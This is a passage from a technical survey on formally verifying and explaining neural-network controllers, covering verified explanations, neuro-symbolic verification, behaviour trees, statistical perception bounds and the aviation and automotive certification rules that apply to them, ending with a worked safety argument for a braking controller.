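- It reuses the case splits from the previous check, since consecutive checks differ by only one or a few features.
- It starts its search for a change of output from the previous near miss and alters only the newly freed features.

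On small networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as testing in groups alone. The table shows its average results for handwritten digits, whose pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1. For the two larger networks, the explanation includes both counterfactuals and unknowns.

| ReLUs | Permitted change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
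| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

For the largest network, computing the older kind of explanation took about four hours per digit, and the verifier found no changes of output. With the new definition, the verifier found a change for 207 of the 457 pixels. These averages come from only three images, and researchers had trained the network to be easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

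### Targeted explanations

Some mistakes are worse than others, as with the ACAS Xu advisories, but most explanation methods treat them all alike. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* that an explanation for a stop sign may mostly reflect the risk of mistaking it for "no passing", if that error is easier to cause than the far more dangerous one of mistaking it for "60 kph".

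In ViTaX, the user names a dangerous alternative to the correct class. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two. It then searches for the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε while the correct class still scores higher than the alternative. With 16 pixels, it might find that the top 16 fail this test, the top 8 fail, the top 4 pass and the top 6 fail. It then tries the top 5, and if they pass, they are the explanation. Because each check halves the remaining possibilities, an image with 1,024 pixels needs about ten checks.

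The guarantee applies when the listed features change and the others stay fixed, which is the reverse of an abductive explanation. For the stop sign, no change of up to ε in the listed pixels can make "60 kph" score higher than "stop". The network could still output a third class, or output "60 kph" if other pixels changed as well.

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on digits, letters, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing. They report that its explanations were over 30% better than those of existing methods on their measure of fidelity. For safety, being able to choose the target matters more than this score, because engineers can use limited computing time on the mistakes that a hazard analysis has identified.

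### Explanations that relate several features

The explanations so far fix individual features or let them vary by a set amount, so they cannot express a relation such as "the distance is more than twice the speed". Kolárik and colleagues' survey therefore defines a more general kind, the space explanation, which is any formula about the inputs that guarantees the class.

For the toy car at 50 metres and 10 metres per second, an abductive explanation is "*d* = 50 and *v* = 10". An interval version could be "*d* ≥ 45 and *v* ≤ 20". The space explanation "*d* ≥ 20 and *d* > 2*v*" covers all these cases and many more.

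Solvers can derive such formulas from a single proof. The solver searches for an input that has exactly the given values but a different class. Its proof that none exists uses only some of the facts about the input. Craig interpolation extracts from this proof a weaker condition that still rules out every other class. This needs one query instead of one per feature, but the query becomes very hard for networks with many layers.

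The neuron-activation method of Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues makes this query easier. Their program records which hidden units are active for the given input. It fixes some units in their recorded state and has the solver try the recorded state first for others. It chooses the units by moving from the input towards another class and checking which units change.

In the toy car example, *h*₁ is active and *h*₂ is inactive at 50 metres and 10 metres per second. Forcing both to stay that way gives exactly "*d* ≥ 20 and *d* > 2*v*", and the solver has no cases to split. But this formula excludes inputs where the network accelerates with both units active, such as the stationary car at 12 metres. Forcing more units makes the problem easier to solve but can make the explanation less general.

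Kolárik and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed VeriX and the earlier interpolation method on digits and traffic signs, especially for deep networks. They acknowledge that the formulas are still large and complex. Users would normally see a picture derived from the formula, which takes seconds to produce.

### Explaining a network and a reasoning program together

Some systems pass a neural network's outputs to a program that applies explicit rules. To explain a decision made this way, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) first find which of the network's outputs were enough to produce it, then explain only those outputs in terms of pixels (*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*).

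In one example, a system decides whether one handwritten binary number is greater than another. A neural network classifies each digit separately, and a rule compares the results. The first number is 000 and the second is 101, so the answer is no. The leading digits settle the comparison, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. The program therefore explains only why the network classified those two digits as 0 and 1.

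In another example, which resembles Pacman, the system finds the length of the shortest path that avoids ghosts and reaches a flag on a 5 × 5 grid. To explain why the path cannot be shorter than five steps, the program removes ghosts one by one. If the shortest path stays the same length without a ghost, that ghost is not part of the explanation.

The division also makes verification easier. The network takes one cell of 20 × 20 pixels at a time as input, not the whole 100 × 100 pixel grid, so it can be much smaller than a network that finds the path from the full image. The method requires the network to process each cell independently, so it would not work without changes for a network that uses neighbouring cells as context.

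The combined explanation can contain more pixels than the final decision requires. It guarantees that the network classifies a certain cell as a ghost, although the path might be just as long if the network classified that cell as anything other than empty.

### Objections to proved explanations

A guarantee that covers every combination of feature values also covers combinations that never occur. For example, if medical data had separate features for sex and pregnancy, an explanation would have to hold for pregnant men. Kolárik and colleagues' survey restricts each feature to a finite range because a network's behaviour is unpredictable far outside its training data, but this does not exclude impossible combinations.

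The guarantee is still correct for realistic inputs, but the explanation may be longer than necessary. For the toy car at 50 metres and 10 metres per second, speed is in the explanation only because the car could travel at 25 metres per second or more. If its motor limits it to 20, distance alone is enough. Engineers can add such facts to the solver's formula.

Nobody can write down a formula that describes all realistic images. Limiting each pixel's change to ε keeps the inputs close to a real image, but the guarantee then covers too few of the changes that matter. Fog or a sticker on a traffic sign can easily change pixels by more than ε.

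A person can't learn much from an explanation that contains 457 of an image's 784 pixels. De Palma and colleagues reply that the pixels for which the verifier found a change are more informative than the rest. In one of their pictures, those pixels suggest how the digit could turn into a different one. But on the largest networks, there are still hundreds of them. A short list from a method such as Anchors is easier to read, but in the tests above it often did not guarantee the output.

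A decision can have several minimal explanations, and seeing only one can also mislead. A speed of 30 metres per second and a distance of 8 metres were each enough to prevent acceleration, but someone who learns only about the speed might think the distance was irrelevant. Similarly, if an explanation for a pneumonia patient leaves out asthma, it shows only that asthma could not change this decision while the listed features stayed the same, not that the network ignores asthma.

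In the car example, the only contrastive explanation contains both features, so the driver would have to change both to get a different prediction. Programs can list every minimal explanation for many decision trees in a practical amount of time, but finding even one for a large neural network can take more than an hour.

An explanation can be correct even when the decision is dangerous. For the stationary car 12 metres from an obstacle, a solver can prove that "*d* = 12 and *v* = 0" guarantees acceleration, but the proof does not establish whether the car should accelerate.

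Someone who knows the requirement can still use the explanation to find the fault. For example, "The car accelerates whenever it is stationary 12 metres from an obstacle" describes behaviour that breaks a rule against accelerating within 12 metres. But an explanation covers only inputs that share the listed values or lie close to the original one, so ruling out the same fault at every other distance and speed requires a proof of the rule itself.

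## Systems that mix neural networks and logic

Because distance is one of the network's inputs, a solver can prove that the toy car never accelerates within 10 metres of an obstacle. But when the input is a camera image, nobody can write a formula that identifies which images contain an obstacle. One response is to let the specification refer to a neural network. Another is to place the network inside a control program whose other parts are ordinary logic, and to check the whole program.

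### A stop sign in a formula

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xuan Xie, Kristian Kersting and Daniel Neider consider the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign is in view. Writing this rule as a formula over pixels would require covering every position, angle, shape and colour in which a stop sign can appear. They point out that machine learning would not be needed to detect stop signs if anyone could write such a formula.

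They therefore train another network, *g*, to recognise stop signs and use its output in the formula. If *f* is the network that drives the car, the rule becomes:

for every image *x*, if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate"

The condition *g*(*x*) = "yes" is a neural predicate, a statement whose truth depends on a network's output. Xie and colleagues call *g* a specification network.

Xie and colleagues' program translates both networks into one formula, in which they receive the same image, and searches for a violation, an image for which *g* outputs "yes" and *f* outputs something other than "decelerate". Existing verifiers can handle this formula because they can treat the two networks as one larger network. Xie and colleagues used Marabou and did not have to change its core substantially.

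In an invented example, a camera outputs only two numbers between 0 and 1, the amount of red *r* and the amount of white *w*. The specification network detects a stop sign if ReLU(*r* + *w* − 1) is above 0.5. The car's network brakes if ReLU(2*r* − 1) is above 0. The car would fail to brake for a detected stop sign only if *r* + *w* > 1.5 and *r* ≤ 0.5. This would require *w* to be above 1, which is impossible, so the car brakes for every stop sign that the specification network detects.

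Suppose the paint on a real stop sign has faded, so that *r* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.9. The specification network computes 0.3 and does not detect the sign. The car's network computes 0, so the car drives on. The proof is still correct, because the rule applies only when *g* outputs "yes".

### Proofs and counterexamples for digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on networks that classify handwritten digits or German traffic signs.

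| Property | Specification network *g* | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If *g* detects a class, *f* outputs that class | detector for one class | refuted, with one timeout | proved |
| *f* is confident about images that resemble the training data | autoencoder | refuted | refuted |
| *f* and *g* give nearly the same outputs | another classifier | refuted | refuted |

The experiments consisted of 2,200 tasks, each limited to 30 minutes on a laptop. By the paper's count, only 50 of them concerned the property that was proved. The networks were small. For that property, the traffic sign classifier had three layers of 12 units, and each detector had three layers of five units.

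An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It usually does badly on images unlike its training data, so a small rebuilding error suggests a realistic image. Without the condition that this error be small, the solver's counterexamples for digits were mostly random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. With it, the two counterexamples printed in the paper are much easier to recognise. However, the proof no longer covers images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, which could include a snow-covered sign.

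The proofs for traffic signs are surprising because they cover every possible image, including noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of 16 × 16 pixels explains this result. Another possibility is that some detectors never output "yes", in which case no image could violate the rule, even if the classifier never recognised that sign. Xie and colleagues do not report how accurate the detectors were. Engineers can test for this problem by running each detector on photographs of its sign, since a single "yes" would rule it out for that detector.

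### When the specification network is wrong

If the proof succeeds, the specification network *g* also misses every stop sign that *f* ignores. The car's miss rate therefore cannot exceed *g*'s, whatever the mix of images. For example, if *g* misses 1% of signs in snow, the car misses at most 1% of signs in snow.

Engineers need labelled photographs to measure the miss rate of *g*, and they could use the same photographs to test *f* directly. The proof still provides a useful guarantee, because they can test *g* once and reuse the result for every new version of *f*. The guarantee also covers signs that nobody photographed, provided that *g* would recognise them.

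False alarms cause a different problem. If *g* mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the rule requires the car to brake for the balloon. If *f* correctly doesn't brake, the solver will report a counterexample, and a person has to look at the image to find out that *g* was wrong.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under test, preferably with a different architecture. The two networks are then less likely to overlook the same signs, so the solver can find more of the car's faults. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. A reference network would receive more scrutiny than one a manufacturer trains for its own use, but it would still miss some signs.

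A simpler option is to install *g* in the car and brake whenever it outputs "yes". The car then obeys the rule without any proof about *f*. This needs computing power for another network and causes some unnecessary braking.

### Statistical bounds on perception error

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, measure how large the perception network's errors tend to be and then prove that the rest of the system is safe for errors of that size. They write the network's estimate as the true value plus an error, so they don't have to define what a camera image shows and the verifier doesn't have to process pixels.

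The bounds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on future ones:

1. Engineers record many runs of the system, with the true states and the network's estimates.
2. A program divides the possible states into regions, such as "obstacle near" and "obstacle far".
3. For each region, it finds the largest error in each run and sorts these values.
4. It takes a value near the top of each list as the error bound for that region.
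5. A closed-loop verifier calculates every state the system could reach if all errors stay within their bounds.

With *N* runs, *M* regions and a permitted failure probability of α, the bound in each region is the value at position

(*N* + 1) × (1 − α/*M*)

in the sorted list, rounded up. For 199 runs, two regions and a failure probability of 5%, this is 200 × 0.975, so the bound is the 195th smallest of the 199 values. Dividing α by *M* ensures that the chance of exceeding a bound in any region adds up to at most 5%.

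Separate regions help because perception errors depend on the situation. For example, images blur more at high speed. Suppose the toy car's distance now comes from a camera, with an error of up to 1 metre for near obstacles and 6 metres for far ones. The car's network never accelerates when it receives a distance of 10 metres or less. The 1-metre bound therefore guarantees that the car doesn't accelerate when the true distance is 9 metres or less. A single 6-metre bound for all distances would guarantee this only up to 4 metres.

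If no reachable state is a collision, the probability of a collision in a new run is at most 5%. This guarantee holds only if the model of how the vehicle moves is correct and new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For example, it does not cover fog if the engineers recorded only on dry days. Waite and colleagues also assume that the same controller was in use during the recordings, since a different one could take the vehicle into different states.

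A failure probability of 5% is far too high for most safety-critical systems, and reducing it takes a lot of data. The position in the list cannot exceed *N*, so the method needs at least *M*/α − 1 runs. With two regions, a failure probability of 5% requires at least 39 runs, while one in a million requires about two million.

This approach requires engineers to trust measurements rather than another network, such as a specification network. Engineers could instead train a network to generate camera images for the verifier, but Waite and colleagues question whether it would represent the real world well enough. They also note that pixel-level verification is hard to scale.

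They tested their method on mountain car, with a network that estimates the car's state from images. The sets of reachable states were much smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds vary over time instead of by region. Smaller sets make it easier to prove that a system avoids danger. The follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), adds a test on a one-tenth-scale racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. Its method lets the failure probability differ between regions and merges overlapping sets of reachable states. Without merging, a set that crosses a border between regions splits into separate cases, which quickly become too numerous.

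### How a behaviour tree works

A behaviour tree is a control program that schedules actions. Game developers first used behaviour trees for video game characters, and engineers now use them for drones and industrial robots. Despite the similar name, they work differently from decision trees. A decision tree follows one path to one leaf and always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a behaviour tree can run several leaves in turn, store information about earlier events and continue an unfinished action.

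At regular intervals, the tree receives a signal called a tick and starts again from the top. Each leaf either checks a condition or performs an action, and then returns "success", "failure" or "running". The nodes above the leaves use these results to choose what runs next. A *sequence* runs its children in order and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A *selector* runs its children in order and stops at the first one that does not fail. All nodes share a memory called the blackboard.

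Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, add neural networks to the leaves. One of their trees steers a drone across a grid of squares with obstacles. At the top is a selector with two children:

- a sequence that checks whether the drone needs a new target and, if so, requests one;
- an action that runs a network and moves the drone one square.

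When the drone has reached its target, the check succeeds and the request returns "running", so the selector stops there. On the next tick the check fails, so the sequence fails and the selector goes on to the move. The network takes the coordinates of the drone and the target as inputs and outputs one of four directions or "stay".

### Translation to a model checker

A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a behaviour tree, its surroundings and its specification into input for the model checker nuXmv. nuXmv then considers every way the surroundings can change, such as a new target appearing at random.

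BehaVerify translates each tick of a behavior tree into a single step. When the translation used a separate step for each node, nuXmv took 53 seconds to check one property of a tree with 263 nodes, and checking trees about twice that size exceeded the five-minute limit. With one step per tick, nuXmv checked a tree with 2,055 nodes in 2.2 seconds.

The translation also has to include the network. In table mode, each input must be a whole number within a fixed range. BehaVerify runs the network on every combination of inputs and stores the outputs in a table, which replaces the network in the model. With *k* inputs that each have *n* possible values, the table has *n*ᵏ rows.

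| Inputs | 10 values each | 50 values each | 100 values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 6.25 million | 100 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 312.5 million | 10 billion |
| 8 | 100 million | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ |

Each additional input multiplies the number of rows by *n*. A table covering every possible image would be too large to build, since there are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) different images even at 16 × 16 pixels in pure black and white.

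Network size hardly matters in table mode, because nuXmv works only with the table. The network can also use any kind of unit, not just ReLUs. Rounding is less of a problem than with Reluplex because the table records the network's outputs as computed on a computer, but the drone's own computer must still produce the same outputs.

The symbolic modes instead encode the network's layers for nuXmv, which avoids the table but makes the model checker do the network's arithmetic. In 2025, Serbinowska and colleagues tried this with fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of binary digits after the point. On a small grid, proving that the drone never enters an obstacle took 53 seconds for a network of 100 units and 153 seconds for one of 300, compared with 0.07 seconds for either network with a table. The 2026 version can also encode layers with real numbers, but all its published experiments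 use tables, so there is little evidence that the symbolic modes can handle problems too large for a table.

### Drones that avoid obstacles but get stuck

The main experiments check whether the drone always stays out of obstacles and whether it eventually reaches every target that isn't inside one. The table combines results from both papers. The networks on the 10 × 10 grid each had 1,000 hidden units, and the percentages are their accuracy on the training data.

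| Grid and network | Rows in table | Never enters an obstacle | Reaches every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, 100% | 10,000 | proved in 0.9 seconds | proved in 9 seconds |
| 10 × 10, 99.95% | 10,000 | proved in 1 second | refuted in 33 seconds |
| 50 × 50 | 6.25 million | proved in 29 seconds | stopped after an hour |

At 99.95% accuracy, the network makes about five errors in 10,000 combinations, which was enough for the drone to stop and never reach its target. Checking the network alone would not easily reveal this fault, because "stay" is a safe output on any single tick and becomes a failure only when the tree keeps running the network in the same position.

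Symbolic parts can be faulty too. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt another group's drone behaviour tree, which contained no neural network. The drone was supposed to land when its battery became critical. Using BehaVerify, they found that while the drone was responding to a low battery, the tree could skip the check for a critical level, so the drone would not land. The other group's specification had not covered the battery.

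### ACAS Xu as a behaviour tree

Serbinowska and colleagues also built a behaviour tree for a simplified ACAS Xu in 2025. The aircraft fly at the same altitude, so the system uses only five of the 45 networks, and the tree selects one based on the previous advisory. The largest test used 151 distances around 10,000 feet, five values for each of two angles and 11 for each of two speeds, for a total of 456,775 combinations.

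The researchers checked simple properties, such as that a strong left turn is followed by a weak left turn. For 109,989 combinations, nuXmv built the model in 21 seconds and checked it in 12. For 456,775 combinations, it took almost two minutes to build the model, and the researchers stopped the check after another ten minutes. The 50 × 50 grid was easier, even though it had nearly 14 times as many combinations as this larger model. The researchers suspect that the difficulty comes from five large tables all affecting the same variable.

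The drone moves from square to square, so its table covers every case in the model. Aircraft can be 10,000.5 feet apart, but a table of whole numbers does not include the network's output at that distance. A network verifier can cover the values in between, as in the hybrid of networks and tables for ACAS Xu. Serbinowska and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which a network verifier proves a few properties of each network and nuXmv uses those properties instead of a table.

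Serbinowska and colleagues also modelled a whole encounter, with positions heavily rounded and a new advisory every six seconds. Building the model took 40 seconds, and nuXmv then proved in 9 seconds that the aircraft are at least 200 feet apart each time an advisory is issued. However, two aircraft that approach each other at 1,200 feet per second cover 7,200 feet in six seconds, so they could collide between advisories. Serbinowska and colleagues say that this model cannot support an argument that ACAS Xu is correct.

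### Foundation models in cars and drones

Foundation models, such as language models and models that process text and images together, are very large networks trained on broad data. Engineers are starting to build them into vehicles and robots. Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda for assuring such systems without verifying the foundation model itself.

In the design by Zheng and colleagues, the model helps build a symbolic description of the scene, such as a list of objects with their positions and relations, rather than controlling the vehicle directly. Other components plan from that description. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes and what it must deliver. A perception component might have to report distances to within 1 metre in daylight, and a proof about the planner could then use that figure. Zheng and colleagues cite the error bounds of Waite and colleagues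 as an example of what a contract could contain.

During operation, a monitor checks whether the vehicle is still within safe limits. If not, it blocks the foundation model's action or hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This arrangement, called Simplex, needs no proof about the model, but the monitor must act early enough. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop, so a monitor that waits until an obstacle is 12 metres away would act too late.

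The monitor also depends on perception. Zheng and colleagues warn that if the scene description leaves out a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct but wrong about the actual scene. They propose recording the uncertainty and origin of each item in the description. This helps when a detection is doubtful, but not when the network misses a pedestrian entirely, because the description then has no entry for that pedestrian. A specification network has the same problem with the faded stop sign.

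Foundation models could also draft specifications, tests and monitors for other programs to check. A checker can reject a formula that contradicts itself, but a person still has to review a consistent formula because the checker cannot determine whether it expresses what the engineers meant.

The agenda reports no experiments, but the work it cites demonstrates individual parts. Examples are TARGET, which uses a foundation model to turn traffic rules into tests for self-driving software, and a safety proof for a neural emergency braking controller. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that realistic systems of this kind cannot yet be completely verified.

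Foundation models are much larger than the ACAS Xu and drone networks. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants, and each of the drone networks with 1,000 hidden units has about 10,000. Foundation models commonly have billions. One with 7 billion, which is small for a foundation model, has about 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Foundation models also take images and text as input instead of a few numbers, and their output can vary from one run to the next.

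Properties for open-ended tasks are also hard to state, so Zheng and colleagues want to start with tasks whose results a program can check independently, then combine evidence about components, and later assure whole vehicles. They leave direct verification of foundation models until last and would begin it with small models that guard a larger one. They argue that safe deployment should not have to wait for that verification.

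## What certification asks for and what these methods supply

Before a controller goes into service, a regulator has to decide whether a proof or a readable decision tree counts as evidence that the controller is safe. For conventional aircraft software, the standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 let manufacturers use formal proofs in place of some tests. Urban and Miné point out that only sound methods qualify.

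These standards assume that people wrote the software to meet requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect each function to a documented requirement and show that the software meets it. Nobody can do this for an individual weight in a neural network. Regulators and standards bodies are therefore writing separate documents for machine learning, but most of these are still drafts or voluntary guidance.

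### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. Its March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, is non-binding guidance that lists objectives for manufacturers and suggests ways to meet them. It covers systems that assist people (level 1) or share tasks with them (level 2). A system that suggests a turn to the pilot would be level 1, and one that makes the turn while the pilot watches and can intervene would be level 2. The network must stay fixed after approval, which excludes the York and NASA networks that learned in service. Issue 02 also excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the networks that VIPER copies.

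Formal proof comes up under two of the objectives. One is to verify that the trained network is robust in adverse conditions, such as fog or inputs chosen to cause errors. EASA calls formal methods promising for this but says they currently seem limited to local evaluations. This is fair for image networks, where proofs usually cover small changes to one picture, but too pessimistic for small networks such as those of ACAS Xu, where proofs cover whole ranges of situations.

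The other objective applies after engineers have converted the network into code for the aircraft's computer. They must verify that the conversion preserved the network's properties, and EASA expects this to require special methods, such as formal methods. EASA therefore expects formal methods to contribute more to checking the conversion than to checking the network's behaviour.

Nine objectives deal with explanation during development and after flights. The manufacturer must identify who needs explanations besides the users (engineers, authorities and accident investigators, for example), what they need them for, and which methods will provide them. The purposes include detecting bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviour. The other objectives are mostly about monitoring. The system must report a confidence level, check that its inputs are within the approved range, and record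 enough data to reconstruct an accident. A manufacturer can meet these requirements without extracting a tree or a rule. EASA also states that explanation is impractical unless there is already confidence in the system's performance, so an explanation cannot make up for weak testing.

EASA (2026) published a draft of Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3, in which the responsible person may be far away or absent. Systems that combine a network with a reasoning program belong to a category that Waller calls hybrid AI in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

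Binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual fields of aviation. According to a summary on the blog 120magl, the first proposal excludes hybrid AI with a high safety impact and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is right, the proposal would not cover a flight controller that combines neural networks and logic.

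Manufacturers have little official advice on how to use formal methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* provides one worked example, applying formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. The estimates guide maintenance on the ground, so people have more time to notice an error than they would in flight control.

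The verifier also needs to be trustworthy. EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if something else fully and independently checks its output. The same reasoning would favour network verifiers that output a checkable proof, because the manufacturer would then have to justify only the small program that checks the proof.

### The joint aviation standard

Manufacturers usually show that they comply with aviation rules by following an industry standard that the regulator recognises. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the US standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, presents a draft of such a standard for machine learning. The draft covers networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

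The draft also goes no higher than development assurance level C. Aviation assigns these levels according to how bad a failure would be, from A for catastrophic failures to E for those with no effect on safety. Level C is for failures that, for instance, greatly increase the crew's workload. A manufacturer could not use the draft to certify a network whose failure alone could cause a crash.

The draft relies on controlled development and measured performance. Its presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A proof that a network meets a threshold everywhere would be good evidence for such a requirement, but so would a convincing series of tests.

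The first ballot on the standard produced about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE then aimed to publish it in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. EUROCAE gives June 2027 as the target date for a separate report on reinforcement learning.

### Cars, industrial equipment and the EU AI Act

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a voluntary document that can come out before a full standard is ready. It extends the existing safety standards for cars to AI and calls for an assurance argument backed by evidence. One of those standards, ISO 26262, recommends but does not require formal verification of conventional software units at its two highest risk levels.

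The ISO/IEC 22440 series covers AI in safety functions generally, such as a program that stops a machine when someone gets too close. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI by how far existing safety standards apply to it. In the first class, engineers can develop and review the system under those standards. In the second they need additional methods, and in the third no known set of methods is enough. A decision tree with 20 leaves could plausibly fall into the first class, since a reviewer can read it like any other program, but a large image network could not. Technical specifications such as the 22440 series are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

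The EU AI Act is already law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Under these duties, a provider must design the system so that users can interpret its output and use it properly. People must be able to oversee the system, and the provider must test it against measures chosen in advance. For some decisions, the person affected can demand an explanation of the part the system played. The Act does not mention or require formal verification, though a proof could support a claim that a system is robust.

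The EU AI Act applies to aircraft through aviation law, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to bring the Act's requirements into aviation. The EU takes a similar approach to cars.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, object that governance standards mostly check whether a company has the right processes, not whether a system's decisions are correct. This criticism is reasonable for the general management standards they cite, but it applies less to EASA's objectives on robustness and code conversion, which a manufacturer can meet only by examining the network itself.

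### A safety argument for a braking controller

The following invented example shows where proofs, trees and explanations fit into a complete argument. A delivery vehicle travels at up to 20 metres per second. Ten times a second, a network receives the measured distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 100 metres, and the speed *v*. It computes:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(3*v* − *d* + 6)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*d* − 55)
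- *b* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1

The brakes go on if *b* is above zero, and ordinary code keeps them on until the vehicle stops.

**Hazard.** The vehicle could hit a stationary obstacle. It could also brake for no reason and cause the vehicle behind to run into it.

**Requirement.** The brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. Up to half a second passes before they act, including the wait for the network's next decision. From a speed of *v* metres per second, the vehicle therefore needs up to 0.5*v* + *v*²/10 metres to stop, which is 50 metres at the full speed of 20. Since *v* is at most 20, *v*²/10 is at most 2*v*, and the vehicle always stops within 2.5*v* metres. The engineers require it to brake whenever the true distance is 2.5*v* metres or less. At 10 metres per second this means braking at 25 metres, although 15 would be enough. They accept the extra caution because a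 requirement without *v*² is easier for a solver to handle.

**Formula.** The distance sensor can read up to 2 metres too far, so the formula includes a 2-metre margin: for every *d* and *v* in range, if *d* ≤ 2.5*v* + 2, then *b* > 0. A network that always brakes would satisfy this, so the engineers add a second formula to prevent unnecessary braking: if *d* ≥ 3*v* + 6, then *b* ≤ 0.

**Proof.** If *d* ≤ 2.5*v* + 2, then *d* is at most 52 and *h*₂ is 0. The weighted sum in *h*₁ is at least 3*v* − (2.5*v* + 2) + 6, which equals 0.5*v* + 4, so *b* is at least 3. If *d* ≥ 3*v* + 6, then *h*₁ is 0 and *b* is at most −1. Both formulas therefore hold.

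**Deployed code.** The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the code's output could be wrong by 0.9 in either direction without violating either formula. The engineers still have to show that the error is no larger than this and that the program on the vehicle's computer matches its source code. Urban and Miné describe tools that aircraft manufacturers use or are considering for such tasks. One bounds rounding errors, another rules out faults such as arithmetic overflow, and a third calculates the longest possible running time, on which the half-second delay depends. The CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like its source, provided the source is free of undefined behaviour, which the second tool can check.

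The table lists the evidence that the methods in the earlier sections could add at each step.

| Step | Evidence from a tree, proof or explanation | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Reading a tree may suggest a hazard that the engineers overlooked | Assurance that the list is complete |
| Requirement | A closed-loop proof that braking at 2.5*v* metres is early enough | Brake tests on wet roads and with worn tyres |
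| Formula | Explanations of odd decisions may show that the formula misses the intention | Tests of the 2-metre limit on sensor error |
| Proof | A solver's result, or an exact tree, covers every input in range | An independent check of the solver or conversion program |
| Deployed code | Proofs about rounding, running time and compilation | Protection against hardware faults |

An exact tree can fill the fourth row, but a surrogate tree can do so only with a proof that it agrees with the network on every relevant input. The exact tree for this network is short: if *d* ≤ 55, brake when *d* < 3*v* + 5; otherwise, brake when *d* < 1.5*v* + 30.

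Most of the remaining doubt is in the upper rows. Suppose a wet road reduces the braking rate from 5 to 3 metres per second squared. From full speed, the vehicle then needs about 77 metres to stop, but the network does not brake until the measured distance is below 60. The vehicle hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. Both formulas are still true, and further work on the network's proof would not have revealed the problem.

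The argument also assumes that the obstacle is visible in time. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a vehicle at full speed, no controller can stop the vehicle in time, so the safety case needs a separate measure, such as a lower speed limit near pavements.

### What 10,000 agreements are worth

Now suppose the network is too large for a solver. The engineers have proved a surrogate tree safe, and they compare it with the network on 10,000 independent random inputs. The two agree every time. If they really disagree on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of this result is

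(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. With 95% confidence, the tree and the network therefore disagree on at most about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that distribution. For any large number *n* of samples without a disagreement, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is no more than about one per billion flight hours. The sampling bound is on disagreements per input, so it must be converted to an hourly rate before the two can be compared. The braking controller makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a rate of 3 in 10,000 would allow about 11 disagreements an hour on average. To show by sampling that there is less than one disagreement per billion hours, the engineers would need about 108 trillion samples.

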